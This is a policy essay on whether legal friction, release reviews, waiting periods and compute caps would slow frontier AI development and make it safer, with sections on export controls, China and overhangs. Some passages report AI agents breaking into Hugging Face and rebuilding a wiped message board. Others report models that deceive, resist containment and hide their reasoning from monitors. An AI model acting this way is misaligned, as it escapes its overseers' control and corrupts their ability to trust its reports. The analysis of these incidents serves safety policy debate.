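China's ban on Bitcoin mining applied only within the country, so miners could escape it by moving abroad. British copyright law has a similar territorial limit, as Getty Images found in its suit against Stability AI.

The United States can follow a company much further, mainly because developers everywhere depend on American chip designs. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its chip licensing rule covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The November rule reaches Malaysian or Japanese data centres that never signed a contract with the US government, because their owners want to keep buying Nvidia chips.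 Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries.

Congress could apply the same approach to American developers. American courts presume that a statute covers only conduct inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a licensing law that did not mention foreign data centres might not cover them. A law that named them could cover any developer with American headquarters, staff or chips. Heninger points out that governments can also enforce a rule based on where researchers live, as well as where they work. To escape, a developer would have to give up its American offices, investors and citizens, and it might still need American chips. A strict federal rule would therefore drive few American companies abroad, though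 foreign rivals could still catch up.

This reach has limits. Auditors have found that BIS struggles to check even physical shipments, and customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a job over several data centres, as Tan explains. Owners who find American conditions too burdensome may buy Chinese chips once enough are available. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the American rules by having officials review applications to sell some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Even so, Beijing steered its companies towards domestic chips. Foreign governments can also retaliate. When Washington extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

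### Has a frontier developer moved?

Alibaba and ByteDance are documented cases of leading developers moving training abroad because of a rule. They did it to get chips that a foreign government had denied them, and their headquarters and most of their researchers stayed in China because they had no need to escape Chinese law. An American developer facing strict limits on training at home would already have the chips but would need a place where American law couldn't reach it.

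There is no well-known case of an American frontier developer moving its training or headquarters abroad to avoid regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Companies have reason to exaggerate such threats, since lawmakers may weaken a bill in response. But the lack of American examples is only weak evidence that developers would stay, because no American rule has yet imposed large costs on training itself.

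The closest example of a headquarters moving is that of a smaller company, Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents on other companies' models. It moved to Singapore in 2025, after American officials had begun examining an investment in it by the US firm Benchmark. The move probably made it easier to keep American investors and customers, but it did not free Manus from Chinese oversight. When Meta agreed to buy the company, China's commerce ministry announced that it would review the sale.

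## Would delay of this kind make AI safer?

Legal obstacles could delay American developers for a while, since most would probably stay in the country if the rules became stricter. The delay would make AI safer only if it slowed the work that creates the danger and if somebody used the time well, though campaigners for delay tend to assume that later is safer.

### What people could do with more time

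Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the pause in AI development that campaigners were calling for in 2023 would have achieved little then, because the models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their misbehaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and break into other people's computers, so researchers now have something worth studying. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk.

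More time would also help people understand what has already gone wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, and the agents built another within days. The company released two frontier models eight weeks apart that summer. A developer that takes two months to understand an incident and replaces its best model every two months will usually be investigating a model it has already replaced.

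Legislators and regulators are slower still, as Europe's late technical standards for high-risk AI showed.

People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). On either view, the weeks or months of delay that legal obstacles have caused so far are much too short.

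For delay to make AI safer, developers also have to spend the time on safety work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by six weeks and planned to spend the time protecting the next model's weights and improving its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards. A lawsuit or permit dispute comes with no such plan. Meta had to wait 11 months to train on Europeans' posts, but the dispute did not oblige it to do any safety work.

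Friction is also hard to time, because nobody knows in advance when the critical period will come. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause well before that period may add little or nothing to the time available during it, and favours limits that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. Courts decide copyright suits years after they are filed, and a county that rejects a data centre in 2026 mostly affects training capacity in 2028 or later, so either delay would fall in the critical period only by luck.

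### Models that stay inside the company

Developers now have much stronger models than the ones they sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe they can safely release the strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for in-house use only.

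Some of what unreleased models can do is already public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff heavily used another unreleased model, called Model 2, for coding, running agents and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

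A rule that delays only release doesn't slow a developer's researchers, but it widens the gap between the models they use and the ones available to the public. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every two months and releases each one a month later. If a review adds three months, each model is four months old when the public gets it, two generations behind the one the researchers are using.

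The effect on safety depends on which danger a rule is meant to reduce. Criminals can't attack a hospital with a model they can't reach, and a later release gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model could find. Constantin reports that Anthropic has itself paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at blocking misuse. Release rules do much less to prevent loss of control, which can begin on the developer's own computers. Mills attributes the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models. Her sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them.

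Delaying a model's release may even make loss of control harder to prevent. Outside researchers can't study a model they can't access, and legislators would judge the danger by models several generations old.

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Anthropic depends on selling access to its models, so it has an interest in saying this. But it has also promised that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones.

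### Do careful developers fall behind?

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone may give up its position without reducing the danger for anyone. Delaying only the leading developer sets the frontier back by no more than its lead over the next one. Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

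Legal friction can put developers behind even if they never chose to slow down, because it causes the most delay for those that obey the law. xAI got its Memphis computer running early by not waiting for air permits. If the developers that ignore permits are also careless about safety, uneven enforcement makes them more likely to lead.

The usual answer is to apply restrictions to every developer. Developers can't easily arrange that among themselves, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

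Amodei also argues that good practice spreads without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Events at OpenAI give this some support. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. But outside evaluators slow a developer only a little, so rivals might not copy a delay as readily.

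Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, and that by competing to build superintelligence it encourages others to do the same (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The objection about careful developers therefore applies strongly to voluntary delay and patchy enforcement, but only weakly to an enforced rule that covers every American developer.

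### Would China catch up?

Such a rule would still not cover Chinese developers. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train their own models on the answers of a stronger American one, a technique called distillation, and they can steal weights and algorithms. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy or steal.

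This argument requires that Chinese developers would be much slower on their own, and their smaller supply of compute suggests that they would be. Many Chinese companies have rivals with about ten times their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) puts the US advantage in compute over China at about nine to one.

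*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post about the period when AI does most AI research, estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for research and training would progress about six times more slowly, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Suppose Chinese developers have a tenth of the compute of American ones and are six months behind when the Americans stop completely. With nothing new to copy, they would need about 36 months to catch up, or between 21 and 48 across that range.

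Chinese developers have stayed only months behind American ones despite having far less compute. If they have done this mostly by copying, American delay would slow them a lot. If they have relied mostly on rented chips, smuggled chips and more efficient training, delay would slow them much less. Outsiders can't yet tell how much each of these contributes. Copying would explain a lag that stays short whatever the American pace, but so would steady improvements in Chinese efficiency.

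The compute figures may also overstate the American advantage. MiniMax and Zhipu are far smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American developers split their country's compute equally, each would have less than twice as much as the Chinese project. If speed depends on compute as in the LessWrong estimate, the six-month lead would then last less than ten months.

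Different kinds of friction affect this race in different ways:

- A release rule keeps new models away from companies that want to distil them, so it may widen the American lead, though it leaves the dangers inside American laboratories as they were.
- Opposition to data centres reduces the advantage in chips that makes a slowdown affordable in the first place.
- A limit on how American companies use their chips slows research but leaves them with the chips, which they could turn back to research if China came close.

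Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that AI abilities spread within months, so a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead gives up lasting protection for a brief lead. That is a good reason not to abolish rules for the sake of speed. But it doesn't follow that delay does little harm, because a lead of a few months is also easy to lose.

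Lifland concludes that the United States can't make AI safe by slowing down alone. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown for both countries. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He would combine slower development with strict limits on chip exports, and he welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting incidents. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, but less so about domestic ones. It notes that the small number of companies in the chip supply chain gives governments unusual leverage.

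### Chips that pile up during a pause

Halting training could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose Congress bans large training runs for a year while companies keep installing chips, and compute grows fourfold. When the ban ends, developers can start runs about four times as large as was possible before. Writers on AI call this stored-up capacity an overhang.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restrictions on training lead to rapid progress later only if lawmakers suddenly lift the limit or developers evade it, and progress can then catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Even then, the world has had a year with weaker AI. The danger is that developers skip the intermediate models, which safety researchers would have studied for early signs of trouble.

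Most current sources of delay create little or no overhang. Local opposition to data centres reduces the number of chips, and pre-release reviews don't stop training. A court order against training on copyrighted text is the most likely exception, because chips would keep arriving while the developer removed that text from its data.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how having fewer chips would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. A horizon that would have doubled every four months would double every eight. The model assumes that AI can't speed up its own progress through better software alone. Amodei says that AI's growing ability to build its successors has driven much faster progress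 since the summer of 2026, so the model probably overstates how much a shortage of chips would slow progress.

People who design slowdowns now try to avoid an overhang. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period during which developers could keep training and would be barred only from using the new model. Blocking training as well would let better algorithms pile up unused and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

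### What compliance costs

Supporters of safety rules often estimate that testing and paperwork add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of a frontier model. Opponents reply that the main drawback is slower development, but the two sides are mostly describing different rules.

If compliance takes 2 per cent of a developer's compute budget, it puts the developer only about five days behind, since the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year. A review that delays a release by 30 days is a far larger loss, even if the review itself costs little, because developers replace their best models so quickly.

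Abiri goes further than most supporters, arguing that well-designed rules can speed up innovation because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. But environmental rules mostly raise a factory's costs and seldom make a company hold back a finished product while its rivals sell theirs, so the finding is weak evidence about waiting periods.

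A safety-testing rule that adds 1 per cent to costs and causes no delay is ideal for campaigners who want safety tests but useless to those who want delay for its own sake.

Compliance can also take up the time of the people who do safety research. Suppose a developer's safety team has $T$ months before AI becomes dangerous. A rule takes up a share $c$ of the team's time and delays the dangerous point by $d$ months. The team gets more research done than it would have without the rule only if $(1-c)(T+d) > T$, which means

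$$d > \frac{cT}{1-c}$$

If dangerous AI is two years away and a safety team spends a tenth of its time complying with a release rule, the rule has to delay dangerous AI by more than 2.7 months for the team to get more safety work done than it would have without the rule. If the rule doesn't slow development at all, the team gets less done, unless the compliance work is itself useful.

Some of the work that developers do for regulators is useful. Staff who test for a regulator whether a model can break into computers learn what they would have wanted to know anyway, but those who write the same report for three states learn nothing new. Developers can also move more staff into safety work, as Anthropic did with more than 100 people, and a law can require such a shift. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring developers to devote about 25 per cent of their compute to safety research and publish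 the code and results, with limited exceptions.

A slowdown can hurt safety research if it keeps researchers away from the strongest models. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this by restricting only research on improving future models. But auditors would have to distinguish that research from safety research, which is difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful.

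### Secrecy and political abuse

Critics of the secretive US reviews of 2026 fear favouritism, while investors complain about uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

Publishing the standards would help, but Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in the same article that developers could game the benchmarks in a published rule. Officials can prevent this by keeping some tests private, though that makes the standards a little less transparent.

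Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, in-house use and releases through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he sees "many huge problems" with it and doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring risk is so poor. He would still rather trust officials than the companies, which would be weighing the risks of their own products.

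The older forms of friction are much harder for one politician to misuse. A copyright suit takes place in open court, and the loser can appeal. County boards vote in public, and no president controls them. But neither process addresses the danger. A judge in a copyright case can't consider whether the defendant's next model might escape human control, and a zoning board looks at noise and water.

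### Measures designed to set the pace

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories were asking for preparation, which many people can support without agreeing that a slowdown should start now. Mowshowitz draws the same distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Before the Hugging Face break-in, he would have opposed forcing a slowdown because the tools were poor and it was too early, but he already wanted developers to move resources into safety.

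There is still no agreed way to pace AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) predicts that governments will soon try it, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless somebody works out the details first. Two designs have received the most attention.

Amodei proposes what he calls a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly stronger model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months after training ends, before companies could use a model for AI research.

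A wait can delay progress by more than its own length, because it applies to every generation of models. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model takes 120 days of work at today's speed, and that each new model doubles the speed of research once staff may use it. Staff keep working with the older model during each wait.

| New model | Ready without a wait | Ready with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
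| First | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 210 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 270 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 300 |

The wait causes no delay at first, but a 75-day delay by the fourth model. If AI did not speed up research, the wait would cause no delay at any stage.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and concluded that the delay would fall well short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Olle Häggström (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI race, finds Anthropic's 14 days grossly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will lead to a critical level of ability, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to at most 84 days.

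**Compute allocation.** Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that research on making models more capable be capped at 15 per cent of the total. In their example disclosure, this research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute, serving customers takes 19 per cent, and other research, including safety, takes 4 per cent. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

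The estimate is plausible on the LessWrong figures. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research compute a little more than fourfold. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, a fourfold cut makes it about three times slower, so six months of work would take about eighteen. The freed chips can serve paying customers, so the cap would cost a developer less than an equal loss of data centres. The cap's main weakness is that a company could label capability research as something else, and auditors would need deep access to notice.

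In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps on research compute about as good as limits on using recent models, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a limit on recent models has more effect later, as AI does more of the research.

| Measure | Slows in-house research? | Estimated delay |
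|---|---|---|
| 2026 pre-release reviews | No, apart from the ban on foreign staff using Fable 5 | None known to training |
| Local opposition to data centres up to late 2026 | Only by reducing compute | Zero to two months of frontier training |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Slightly, since other research continues | Two to three days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait, if repeated for every new model | Yes | Two weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
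| 60-day wait | Yes | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Yes | About two months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
| 15 per cent cap on capability research | Yes | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

All the estimates for the designed measures come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they aren't independent. The model could be badly wrong about how quickly AI will speed up research, but its ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers. Six weeks without pretraining sets development back only days because staff keep improving algorithms and running experiments, so the next run is better prepared when it starts.

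A third approach would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company poses, and the government would set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal approach. Their example limit is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which still allows about an 11 per cent chance over a year. They warn that the method relies on subjective judgements, which makes it more vulnerable than a compute cap to a malicious or incompetent government.

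Designed measures can coexist with lawsuits and state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that complying with it should not protect developers from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but adds that liability alone is not enough, because developers' incentives don't match the public's.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes well beyond friction or a speed limit. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), which opposes it. Such a ban would cover in-house models, which most legal friction misses. It would also create the largest overhang if a later Congress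 repealed it, unless the law also restricted the supply of chips. Chinese developers would remain free to continue, so the ban's effect on safety would depend heavily on how much they rely on copying American models and on whether Washington could negotiate a similar limit with Beijing.
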